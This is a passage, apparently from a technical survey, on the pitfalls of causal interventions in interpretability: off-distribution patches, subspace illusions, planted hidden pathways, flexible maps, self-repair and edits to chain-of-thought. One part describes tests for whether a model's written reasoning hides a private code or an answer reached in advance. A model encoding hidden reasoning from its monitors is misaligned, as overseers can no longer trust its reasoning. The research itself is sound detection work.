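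A stricter check is to keep the state fixed and change the picture. Every output score should stay the same, apart from rounding, so even one prompt can expose a leak. Park and colleagues ran a version of this on MMVP by inserting the final state from one picture into a run on its partner, with the same question. Accuracy fell from 73.3 to 26.7 percent. The two figures add up to 100, as expected, because the model now gives its answer to the other picture, and each question has two options, with opposite correct answers for the two pictures. Park and colleagues present the result as evidence that the answer follows the visual content of the state. But the design lets the picture affect the answer only through the state, so the result is better evidence that the code closed the other routes.

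When one of these checks fails, the researcher has to look for indirect routes, such as question tokens that have attended to the picture or a cache filled before the mask took effect. Even the number of tokens can leak information if it varies with the input.

Other checks concern what the state contains. If the state should hold only certain concepts, accuracy shouldn't exceed what those concepts can support, but on MPI3D it did. If the state is text, it might contain a private code that only the model can read. Viteri and colleagues tested for this by giving one model's reasoning to Mistral, Phi-3.5 and GPT-2. As training progressed, the reasoning made the right answers more probable for these models too. GPT-2 is too weak to decode a sophisticated code, so much of the useful content was probably in plain language. But this test can't detect whether the model worked out the answer before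 writing the reasoning, because a plain statement of the answer would also help GPT-2.

To test for that, a researcher can edit the reasoning and predict the new answer. Suppose the reasoning includes "34 + 52 = 86, and now I multiply by 7". The researcher changes 52 to 53 and 86 to 87, deletes everything after that sentence, and has the model answer without the question. If the model computes its answer from the written sum, the answer should be 609. If the answer is still 602, the text must carry the original answer in some other form.

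## When the answer changes but the model does not normally use the state

Editing a state can make a model give the predicted answer even if the model does not normally use that state. The edited state may be off-distribution, meaning unlike any the network produces on ordinary inputs, and later layers may respond to it in a way they otherwise never do.

### Harmless and misleading divergence

Even a patch made entirely of natural values can produce a state the model doesn't normally produce. Suppose the states for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) both lie on its edge, but taking the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that exhaustively swapping single coordinates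 produces points outside every shape except a box aligned with the axes. They also tested three common methods, including distributed alignment search (DAS), on language models, and all three moved states away from the natural distribution.

Such divergence is harmless if it does not affect the later computation. When a weight matrix W maps a vector v to zero, W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v to the state h does not change the product. If later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, changing it from 5 to 1 has no effect, even if a 1 never occurs alongside the rest of that state.

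Grant and colleagues call divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs. In their example, a state of four numbers feeds three units, each of which outputs 0 unless its input is positive. The network answers A if the outputs add up to more than 0, and B otherwise. There are two kinds of A input and two kinds of B input. The researcher subtracts the average B state from the average A state and adds the difference to each B state.

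| State | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| B, first kind, plus the difference | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | A |
| B, second kind, plus the difference | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | A |

The intervention succeeds on both kinds of B input. On the second kind it works through unit 1, as some natural A inputs do, but on the first kind it works only through unit 3, which no natural input activates. Someone who looked only at the answers couldn't tell these successes apart.

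As one safeguard, Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited state to the nearest point between natural A states and checking whether the answer stays the same. In the example, this removes the success through unit 3, but it also removes the success through unit 1. In both cases the nearest point is the average A state, for which the network answers B, so a point between natural states isn't necessarily one the network handles correctly.

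A hidden pathway can also have effects that appear only in other contexts. In an extended version of the example, the same edit leads to answer A in one context and to a third answer, C, in another context that would not have produced C on its own.

To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues train DAS with a loss that pulls each edited state towards the average of natural states with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, adding a small amount of this loss to the usual one reduced divergence without lowering accuracy. On synthetic data, training DAS on a modified version of the loss alone reduced one measure of divergence to 0.007, compared with 0.032 for the usual loss, and accuracy was above 99 percent with either. They acknowledge that less divergence lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out, and that they have no general way to identify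 the harmful cases.

### The subspace illusion

A hidden pathway can also come from the geometry of patching along a single direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) call the result an interpretability illusion in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Suppose one part of a network holds (1, 0) on one kind of prompt and (−1, 0) on another, and the output reads only the second coordinate. That coordinate is always 0, so this part contributes nothing, and the network must get its answer by another route. Now patch the second kind of prompt from the first along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2:

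h(new) = h + [v · h(donor) − v · h] v = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output changes. Copying the whole donor state would have given (1, 0) and changed nothing.

Makelov and colleagues call the first coordinate disconnected, because it differs between the prompts but doesn't affect the output, and the second dormant, because it affects the output but doesn't vary. Patching along either one alone has no effect. The diagonal combines the first coordinate's variation with the second's influence, and DAS can find it because it searches for any direction that changes the answer as intended.

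They looked for this in GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task with sentences about Mary and John. The variable was which name comes first. They ran DAS on the MLP in layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to the task, and on the residual stream after that layer. The MLP computes 3,072 values and compresses them to 768, so at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions are disconnected. They split each direction that DAS found into a disconnected part and a connected part. In the residual stream, "connected" means readable by the three attention heads that fetch the name. In the table, the preference lost is the share of the logit difference between the two names that the patch removed. A value above 100 percent means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

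| What they patched | MLP: preference lost | MLP: answers switched | Residual stream: preference lost | Residual stream: answers switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its connected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its disconnected part | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

Removing the direction's disconnected part makes little difference in the residual stream but eliminates most of the effect in the MLP, even though that part of the MLP direction cannot affect anything downstream. Patching the MLP's whole state slightly strengthened the preference for the right name, so the MLP does not normally carry this variable to the answer.

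The state (1, 0) in the small example can also be described as half of (1, 1) plus half of (1, −1), which push the output in opposite directions. Similarly, the MLP may really contain two signals that cancel, and the patch may change only one. Makelov and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. Those weights had learned nothing, so a patch's success doesn't show that training put a useful signal there.

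Makelov and colleagues expect such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components communicating through the residual stream. In GPT-2 XL, they found directions that changed the facts the model recalled, such as the Eiffel Tower's location, which changed from Paris to Rome. The effect again vanished when they removed the disconnected part. This may explain why researchers can rewrite a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. They recommend using DAS in the residual stream, where information can't skip past the patch at that position, and checking which components write to and read from the direction.

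### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, accept the mathematics but reject the word "illusion". They regard the findings as facts about how networks represent information, and think natural states will usually vary along some directions that later layers ignore.

Wu and colleagues' main argument uses another toy network from the original paper. For an input x, three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so it equals x. Everyone agrees that the third unit carries the signal. With x = 1 and a donor value of 5, patching the third unit changes the output to 5, but they calculate that patching only the connected part of that direction gives 1.8. A test that flags any direction whose effect shrinks without its disconnected part would therefore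 wrongly reject the third unit.

The number depends on whether the connected part is rescaled. Wu and colleagues leave it at its own length, about 0.45, whereas the patching formula assumes a direction of length 1. After rescaling, the output is 5 again and the correct direction passes, but so does the illusory one, the diagonal of the first two units, because its connected part points the same way. Without rescaling, both fail, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network either way, which supports the reply's broader point. The test does work in the two-number example, where the connected part has no effect with or without rescaling.

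Wu and colleagues also dispute the experimental evidence. The MLP direction switched only 4.2 percent of answers. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure, because their own studies often reach about 85 percent. The share of preference lost can also exaggerate small effects. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, with the rest going to the other name, it removes half of the logit difference but changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that losing nearly half the preference is a lot for one component, because several components usually contribute to it. Wu and colleagues also object that each direction in the experiments on facts was trained and tested on the same pair, so the result may show only that some direction can force the donor's answer.

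The two sides have since moved closer. Atticus Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the conference version of the original paper, *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024). That version adds that the effect seems strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. The two sides still disagree about how common the problem is and what to call it. On the GPT-2 evidence, Makelov and colleagues are right that the MLP direction doesn't show normal use, because patching the whole MLP didn't have the same effect. But a researcher who required a high rate of switched answers would not have been misled by it, as Wu and colleagues argue.

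### Planted pathways

A high success rate protects the researcher only if hidden pathways rarely produce one. To test this, one needs cases in which the correct explanation is known. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, created them by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each added unit computes

a(x) = max(0, u · x − b),

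where x is the input to a later MLP, u is a direction and b is slightly higher than u · x ever gets on the test prompts. If u · x never exceeds 3 and b is 3.2, the unit stays silent until an intervention pushes the state past 3.2. The models' ordinary answers therefore don't change. Liu and Chen can also switch the pathways off, and if a successful intervention then stops working, it had succeeded through the wrong mechanism.

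Four kinds of pathway were built. One adds new silent units, one drives a single existing neuron, and one drives 64 existing neurons. These first three are visible because at least one unit leaves its natural range. The fourth drives 128 neurons but keeps each within its natural range, so only their combination is unusual.

The models had to choose "is" or "are" to match a noun, and "he" or "she" to match a person. On the pronoun task, when DAS trained on a model with visible pathways, 81 to 100 percent of its successes relied mainly on those pathways. It sometimes changed most answers, including about 90 percent in GPT-2. On the "is" or "are" task, where the models' own signal is stronger, the share of successes that relied mainly on the pathways ranged from 0.2 percent for one pathway type in GPT-2 to 76 percent for one in Qwen. A search that rewards only the right answer will use a hidden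 pathway if that is easier than using the model's own mechanism.

Liu and Chen largely prevented this in GPT-2 by penalising DAS for unusual activity in later layers. On the pronoun task with visible planted pathways, the share of successes that relied mainly on those pathways fell from at least 98.5 percent to under 5 percent, while the success rate fell only from 94–98 percent to 87–89 percent. The penalty did not help when they barred DAS from the directions that carry the model's own signal. DAS then succeeded less often, and at least 92 percent of its remaining successes on that task still relied on the planted pathways.

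### Measuring distance and clamping later layers

On the pronoun task, an edited state's distance from the nearest natural state was worse than guessing at detecting wrong-mechanism successes. Liu and Chen scored several detectors by AUC-ROC, here the chance that a detector ranks a random wrong-mechanism success as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5, while this distance scored between 0.21 and 0.46, so the wrong-mechanism successes tended to be closer to natural states than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while a genuine success often requires a larger change.

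Their alternative examines the layers after the intervention. They record the range of each MLP neuron on natural prompts that lead to a given answer. They then repeat the edited run, forcing every later neuron to stay within its range for the answer that the edited model gave. If LD is the logit difference in the edited run, LD(clamped) is its value in the repeated run, and s is the sign of LD, the hidden-pathway contribution is

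HPC = max(0, s × [LD − LD(clamped)]) / median |LD| on natural prompts.

Suppose the edit gives a logit difference of −4, clamping weakens it to −1, and the typical size on natural prompts is 3. Then HPC is (4 − 1)/3 = 1, meaning that activity outside the natural ranges contributed as much as a typical logit difference on natural prompts. If later layers ignore the edit's divergence, it doesn't affect how much clamping removes, so harmless divergence doesn't raise the score.

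The table gives the range of AUC-ROC scores across the four models and two tasks.

| Detector | Visible pathways | Pathways within natural ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest natural state | 0.21–0.62 | 0.20–0.54 |
| Clamping | 0.82–1.00 | 0.39–0.94 |
| Projection, then clamping | 0.82–0.99 | 0.48–0.90 |

The high scores for visible pathways come partly from the experiment's design. Clamping a normally silent unit to its natural range switches it off, and Liu and Chen define a wrong-mechanism success in almost the same way. They treat these results as a sanity check and the last column as the real test.

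Clamping alone often fails there because no single neuron has unusual activity. The projection version first moves each layer's activity to a region spanned by its 30 nearest natural neighbours, which can remove an unusual combination. It scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's "is" or "are" task, but only 0.57 on GPT-2's pronoun task and 0.48 on Qwen's. No detector tested on Qwen's pronoun task was reliably better than guessing, so the problem remains unsolved.

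### How often this happens in unmodified models

The planted pathways show what can go wrong but not how often, so Liu and Chen applied the clamping test to models without planted pathways and measured the share of successful interventions with an HPC above 1. For ordinary patching, DAS and adding average differences, that share was at most 0.8 percent in GPT-2 and Pythia, and zero in Qwen.

They then made the test harder by preventing DAS from using the direction it had originally found and the direction along which the states varied most. In Pythia-6.9B, this restricted search still succeeded 2,232 times across three tasks, and none of those successes had an HPC above 1. This is probably because the model's own signal extends over more directions than the two they excluded. In Qwen, the HPC was above 1 for 49 of 154 successes on the "is" or "are" task and 10 of 71 on the pronoun task, but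 for none of the 206 on the name-completion task.

The Qwen cases all occurred at the last token and involved normally active neurons that the intervention had pushed outside their usual range. They look like the successes through planted pathways, but Liu and Chen can't confirm that the mechanism is wrong because Qwen has no planted pathway to switch off. Clamping may also overstate the dependence if later layers react to it.

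The low rates elsewhere suggest that visible pathways are rare for standard interventions on these tasks, but nobody yet has a comparable estimate for pathways that stay within natural ranges. In the models with planted pathways, the same threshold caught 80 to 94 percent of the visible cases but at most 2.6 percent of those within natural ranges. The test also clamps only MLP neurons at the final position, so it could miss a pathway that runs through attention.

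### When the map does the computing

Interchange interventions can mislead even without a hidden pathway if the researcher has too much freedom to choose where a variable is stored. DAS searches for the variable along linear directions, but a network may encode it nonlinearly, so a researcher might want a more flexible map. With such a map, the researcher translates the state into the algorithm's variables, swaps one of them, and translates the result back.

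Consider a network that stores two bits, p and q, and outputs 1 only if both are 1. A researcher proposes that it works in two steps. First it computes s, which is 1 if p and q are equal and 0 otherwise. Then it outputs 1 only if s and p are both 1. The proposed algorithm gives the right output for every input, and the following map aligns the two:

(p, q) → (s, p), and back: q = p if s = 1, otherwise q = 1 − p.

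Suppose the base is (1, 0), where s is 0, and the source is (0, 0), where s is 1. Swapping in the source's s gives s = 1 and p = 1, which translates back to the state (1, 1). The network then outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts. The same holds for every pair of inputs, so interchange accuracy is 100 percent. Yet the comparison of the two bits happens in the map, not in the network.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that a sufficiently flexible map can align a network with any algorithm for the task if the network's states keep different inputs distinct and can produce every output, among other fairly weak assumptions. In experiments, they reached 100 percent interchange accuracy on the name-completion task with language models that had random weights. They also aligned the algorithm with the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't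 do the task.

Restricting the map to linear functions avoids this problem, but it assumes that the network stores information linearly, and some variables appear to be stored nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to trade off the map's accuracy against its complexity. In their experiments, simpler maps were enough for a perfect alignment as training progressed, so the complexity of the map a network requires may be more informative than the accuracy it reaches. Networks with random weights can also serve as a baseline, as they do for probes.

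### Effects that any similar change would have

An intervention can also change behaviour simply because the model is sensitive to changes of that kind. This is a particular risk in steering, where a researcher takes the average difference between states from two contrasting sets of prompts and adds this vector to the model's state during a run. If the behaviour changes, the researcher may conclude that the model represents the contrast along that vector and acts on it.

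In 2026, a team at the UK AI Security Institute found that vectors from unrelated contrasts changed the behaviour of the language model GLM-5 as much as the intended vectors did. Comparing the intended vector only with random directions might not reveal this. A vector from an unrelated contrast is a closer match because it is also a difference between states that the network produces.

Some interventions have more specific effects. In the swap test on ReaLVR, inserting latent thoughts from the edited picture often changed the answer to the one for that picture, while inserting thoughts from an unrelated picture had almost no such effect.

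### Moving a computation to another prompt

A claim can be too strong even when several different tests support it. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, studied attention heads in three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using simple questions about arithmetic, comparisons, digits, dates and times. For each type of question, Quirke looked for heads that the model needed more for that type than for others, and checked what a probe could read from them. Quirke then removed the heads and restored their normal output at some positions.

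One group of five heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did well on all these checks for questions that add or subtract clock times. Zeroing the group lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 for other types of question. Restoring the leading head's output at the prompt's positions repaired 82 percent of the damage, compared with only 6 percent at the answer's positions. These results do not establish that this head determines whether the model adds or subtracts.

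If the head's state carried a specific instruction to add, moving it from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The move raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209. But in Quirke's control, where the donor prompt required the same operation as the receiving prompt, the log-probability of the donor prompt's answer rose by 1.338. The scores of unrelated candidate answers rose too. The head's state therefore carried something general about the donor prompt, not a specific instruction to add.

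The earlier checks gave less support than one might expect from their number. Quirke removed heads by zeroing them, so some of the damage may have come from the zeros themselves. Restoring a head's normal output at every position would undo its ablation, whatever the head does. Only the difference between restoring it at prompt positions and at answer positions is informative, and that difference shows when the model needs the head but not what the head contributes.

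Quirke ran the full transfer test on about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and question type, and the computation did not transfer cleanly in any of them. Another experiment tested Qwen on problems of the form (a ± b) × c and (a ± b) + c. A probe could easily identify from the model's states whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction, but adding the corresponding direction did not make the model give the other operation's answer.

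A failed transfer doesn't show that the model ignores the state. The receiving prompt still specifies its own operation, and other heads can read it there, so a head might help select the operation even if it can't override the rest of the network. Similarly, state a in the AND network was necessary, although restoring it alone had no effect.

The method can detect some states that do transfer. It recovered known "function vectors", which represent a task and can make a model perform it, but only in prompts that left the task open. To test whether the method could also find a state that overrides an explicit instruction, Quirke trained three small transformers to add or subtract. One developed a compact state that could override the instruction, and the method found it. That state was in the residual stream, so the experiment doesn't establish that the method would find one in an attention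 head's output.

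## When the answer survives although the model uses the state

The opposite error is to conclude that the model doesn't use a state because removing it left the answer unchanged. Suppose a researcher removes the sum at the closing bracket of "(34 + 52) × 7 =" after layer 12, and the model still answers 602. An attention head may have copied the sum to the "×" position in an earlier layer, and the model can then use the copy, as in the OR network.

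An answer can also survive even if the model has no copy of the removed state, as long as it has more evidence than it needs. Suppose the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is 3, with two heads each contributing 2 and the rest of the network contributing −1. Both heads contribute to the normal answer, but removing either one leaves a difference of 1, so the answer stays right. Removing both leaves −1 and makes it wrong. The example behind Khemais's theorem on patching and ablation has this kind of spare margin.

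In these two cases, the rest of the network can work as it did before the ablation. In self-repair, however, the ablation changes what other components contribute, so the experiment alters what it is supposed to measure.

### The Hydra effect

In 2022, Wang and colleagues described self-repair in GPT-2 small on a name-completion task. When they removed the attention heads that normally supply the right name, other heads partly compensated. They suspected that the cause was dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

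They gave the model factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on another prompt. They then compared the layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the model's top token. The direct effect is the amount the layer's own output adds to that logit, with every other component held at its normal value. The total effect is the change in the logit when later layers are recomputed after the replacement. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, since removing a layer's output can also disrupt later layers.

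Later layers compensated for the ablated layer in two ways. A later attention layer often contributed more than usual, which gave the Hydra effect its name, after the monster that grew new heads. Late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the leading token, lowered it less. Compensation was strongest in the middle layers, where it restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. At layer 23 of 32, a linear fit to the layer's direct effect explained 92 percent of the variation in compensation, and nearly all of the compensation came from the MLPs.

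### Measuring repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads while models read ordinary text. They measured

repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

If a head contributes 0.5 to the logit and removing it costs only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda found repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and very noisy. For the same head, repair could be close to zero on one token and exceed the head's whole direct effect on another.

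Some of the repair came from normalisation. Removing a head's output usually shortens the residual stream vector, so the final rescaling enlarges everything that remains. If the correct token's logit is 10, a 2 percent increase adds 0.2. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling accounts for about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, though they consider the figure only a rough guide. Zero ablation can change the vector's length the most.

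More of the repair came from small groups of MLP neurons that normally counteract the head's output and do so less after the ablation. These neurons differed between prompts. For one head, no neuron was among the ten most important for repair on more than 16 percent of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

### Backups and counterweights

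A repair of 0.3 can arise in two ways when a head is removed. A backup component contributes nothing in the normal run and adds 0.3 once the head is gone. A counterweight component subtracts 0.3 in response to the head in the normal run and stops once the head is gone. Removing the head lowers the output by 0.2 in both cases, but halving the head's contribution can distinguish them because, in this example, the backup stays off until that contribution falls below 0.1.

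| Head's contribution | Total with a dormant backup | Total with a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (normal) | 0.5 + 0 = 0.5 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.1 |
| 0 | 0 + 0.3 = 0.3 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

If the drop is small because a backup took over, the head supplied the full 0.5 in the normal run, and the ablation understates its role. If the drop is small because of a counterweight, the network was already cancelling most of the head's contribution in the normal run, so the drop of 0.2 is the head's true net effect and the direct effect overstates it.

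### Every ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that apparent self-repair is usually the release of counterweights. They asked four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, pairing each true statement with a false one that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two MLP neurons, which they call the core, accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict.

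They then varied the strength of the core's signal. If a core neuron has the value a(x) on a prompt and a(x′) on its partner, its midpoint and contrast are

m = [a(x) + a(x′)] / 2 and Δ = a(x′) − a(x).

Setting the neuron to the value v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ.

A dose of 1 is the normal value, −1 is the partner's value, and 0 is the midpoint, which favours neither verdict. Suppose the clean value is 4 and the partner value is −2. Then m is 1 and Δ is −6, so setting the neuron to zero gives

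λ = 2(1 − 0) / (−6) = −0.33.

Here, zero ablation goes past the neutral point and a third of the way to the opposite signal. The unit discussed earlier has a value of 6 for yes and 4 for no, so setting it to zero on the yes prompts is a dose of −5. That is why the ablation turned every yes into a no.

Other ablations don't control the dose either. Mean ablation is neutral on average if the data are balanced, but a pair with a small contrast can get a large dose, with a magnitude of up to 5.1 in these experiments. Resampling from the same task gives a dose near 1 if the donor has the same answer and near −1 if it has the opposite one. The researcher may therefore be averaging runs where almost nothing changed with runs where the signal was reversed.

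To see how later components respond, Ahmad and colleagues chose directions whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, including individual MLP neurons and parts of attention heads. At each dose, they replaced a direction's value with its value on the partner prompt, where the core had the mirror-image dose. The resulting loss in the verdict's margin is the direction's contribution, E. Within the natural range, from −1 to 1, they propose that it follows a straight line:

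E(λ) = own + γλ.

The constant "own" is what the direction contributes from information that doesn't come through the core. The slope γ is negative for a counterweight and positive for a relay, which passes the core's signal on. For example, if own is 0.1 and γ is −0.4, the contribution is −0.3 in the normal run, 0.1 at the neutral point and 0.23 under the zero ablation above. The same rule gives all three values, so the change of sign between the normal run and the ablation doesn't mean the component switched roles.

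Of the 81 directions that the core could affect, 68 fitted the law with a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and then tested them at 0.5 and −0.5. The median error was 9 percent of a direction's range, and the lines explained 65 to 91 percent of the variation, depending on the model.

They also estimated each coupling's strength from the weights alone, by measuring how closely the core's output aligned with what the later direction reads. These estimates ranked the slopes fairly well, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.82, which suggests that the coupling exists before any ablation, although they predicted the directions' effects in the normal run about equally well.

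On GPT-2 small's name-completion task, seven of the ten later heads that the intervention could reach followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. Earlier work had labelled five of them backups. The strongest counterweight, with a slope of −0.886, was a head already known to suppress names that the model is about to predict. One other head's response was curved but became nearly straight when the researchers controlled the strongest counterweight along with the core.

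### One mechanism or several?

These results make it less likely that most repair comes from components that suddenly switch on, but they don't show that all repair has one cause. The evidence comes from two narrow tasks, and the main experiment used directions with recognisable meanings. The extra doses lay between the fitted ones, so another smooth curve might have predicted them as well. The responses level off beyond a dose of −1. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that a component with no coupling in the normal run could still activate after an ablation.

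"Releasing opposition" can be a misleading description even where the line fits. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small together added 0.57 to the right name's margin in the normal run and 1.68 after the main heads were removed. A line with a high constant and a negative slope can describe this, but the heads as a group already supported the right answer before the removal.

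The two studies' results on normalisation also conflict less than they appear to. Ahmad and colleagues found that normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the response they audited, but they reversed a signal, which need not shorten the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda used outputs from unrelated text, which often shorten it. Differences in dose could explain some of the noise they saw, but nobody has tested the law on ordinary text.

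*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) separated the sources of repair in the name-completion task. When ten name-retrieving heads were removed from GPT-2 XL, the rest of the network restored 0.97 logits. Known suppression heads accounted for 0.32 of this by suppressing the name less, other heads and MLPs for 0.51, and normalisation for 0.14. The 0.51 may include more counterweights, but the experiment can't show how much they contributed because it didn't use graded doses.

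In Pythia models of different sizes, they also removed heads with similar direct contributions. They then repeated the test while holding the responding heads at their normal outputs. The figures are in logits.

| Model | Direct contribution removed | Margin lost | Lost with backup heads held | Lost with backup and suppression heads held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
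| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

In the small model, removing the heads slightly increased the margin, although they had contributed 0.80 to it directly. Most of the damage appeared once the other heads' outputs could not change in response. The larger model had much less suppression to release, about 5 percent of its normal margin compared with 25 percent in the small model. A null result on a small model is therefore a poor guide to a larger one, at least on this task.

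### Finding the backups

*Conditional Co-Ablation*, published in July 2026, starts with a set of primary components that the researcher already knows about, and looks for others that matter more once the set is gone. The score for a component u is

score(u) = effect of removing u after the primaries are gone − effect of removing u while they are present.

The method measures an effect by how much the model's output scores change, so it can be used without knowing the right answers. In the OR network, b gets a high score if a is the known primary. A component that is equally important in both conditions gets a score of zero.

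Gong, Lu and colleagues, who developed the method, tested it on GPT-2 small's name-completion task. Removing the three main heads lowered the right name's margin only from 2.57 to 2.29. Removing them together with the eight known backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects. The new score ranked the backups above other heads with an AUC-ROC of 0.94, compared with 0.60 for single ablation. Measuring importance only after removing the main heads gave at most 0.77, because it also picked out heads that had been important all along.

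The result depended on which heads the researchers removed. They found 16 other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage at similar depths, but conditioning on these gave an average AUC-ROC of only 0.40. In another test, they removed the three main heads and found that holding the eight top-scoring heads at their normal outputs lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for random heads. The selected heads therefore did much of the repair.

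The method is less well established elsewhere. Across 12 tests on four kinds of mechanism, the score agreed with measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, the selected heads completed a circuit better than random heads, but they beat the next most obvious heads for the task in only five of the eight. The researcher also has to know the primary set in advance.

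### When editing a step changes what the model reads

Something similar happens with written reasoning. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI reasoning model, add three-digit numbers step by step. For 111 + 435, the steps are 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers changed the 511 at the start of the second step to 611. If the model computes the next number from the edited step, it should write 641.

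For this step, the model gave the number implied by the edit only 21.1 percent of the time. The edit makes the text inconsistent, since the line before still ends in 511, and the model may respond by reading other parts of the text. The low rate therefore doesn't prove that the model usually ignores what it has written.

To test this, Kang and colleagues recorded the attention weights from unedited runs on 20 other problems and imposed them on the edited runs. The model then followed the edit 73.3 percent of the time. With weights from other edited runs, it did so only 14.7 percent of the time, so imposing fixed weights was not enough to cause the increase. This is good evidence that the model normally reads the written step and that the edit makes it attend elsewhere.

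Patching the edit into different layers supports this interpretation. The model mostly followed the edit when patching began in layers 5 to 19, but kept the original answer when it began earlier or later. Attention may have enough layers left to adjust after an early edit, and the model may have already computed its answer by the time a late edit begins.

But the model doesn't rely on every written step. When it only had to copy the final sum, it ignored an edit to that sum about half the time. The attention result was also weaker for most other steps, which were easy additions the model might be able to do without writing anything. Making the earlier steps agree with the edit would remove one inconsistency, but those steps would still conflict with the original question.

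### Testing for hidden use

The most direct remedy is to remove possible substitutes together. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses only the model's weights to find groups of attention heads that communicate. One group included five heads known for induction, which means continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Removing the whole group reduced this ability by far more than the combined losses from removing the five heads alone and the remaining heads alone.

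Joint ablations need a control that ablates random groups of the same size, and a measure such as the logit difference. In the earlier example with two heads, the logit difference falls by 2 for each head ablated, but accuracy falls only when both are ablated, so accuracy alone can make it look as if one head takes over as a backup for the other.

In a looped model, the intervention may have to continue through every later loop. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* swapped an intermediate concept in Ouro's state and checked whether the answer changed to match. Swapping it only in the second loop worked in 21 percent of trials, compared with 38 percent when the swap continued through all the remaining loops. In the failed second-loop trials, the new answer's median rank worsened from 7 at the end of that loop to 44 by the last one, as the model recomputed the original answer from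 the prompt.

Changing a state by different amounts helps to show whether the model responds gradually or abruptly, and can reveal a small effect on the logits when the answer itself doesn't change. But if an exact copy of the state compensates for every change, this method can't detect the state's role unless the researcher also removes the copy or holds it fixed.

Another option is to measure direct contributions in the intact run, before an ablation can cause other components to compensate. This can identify heads whose removal appears harmless, like those in Pythia-410M. But it misses components that act through later ones. In *The Hydra Effect*, early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect. A component may also make a large direct contribution that another component always cancels.

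Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation, or holding the normalisation factor fixed, to limit repair caused by the intervention itself. Path patching can also restrict the change to one route through the model. Holding other components at their normal outputs limits repair further, but it can combine states that never occur together, so some of the damage may come from that unusual combination.

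Until these tests have ruled out substitutes, the right wording is "not necessary" rather than "not used". For example, a researcher might report that replacing the sum at the closing bracket with a constant lowered accuracy by less than 2 points while all other routes were open. This result doesn't show whether the model reads the sum when it is there. The mixed-stage control, for instance, used its latent thoughts even though it did better on arithmetic without them.
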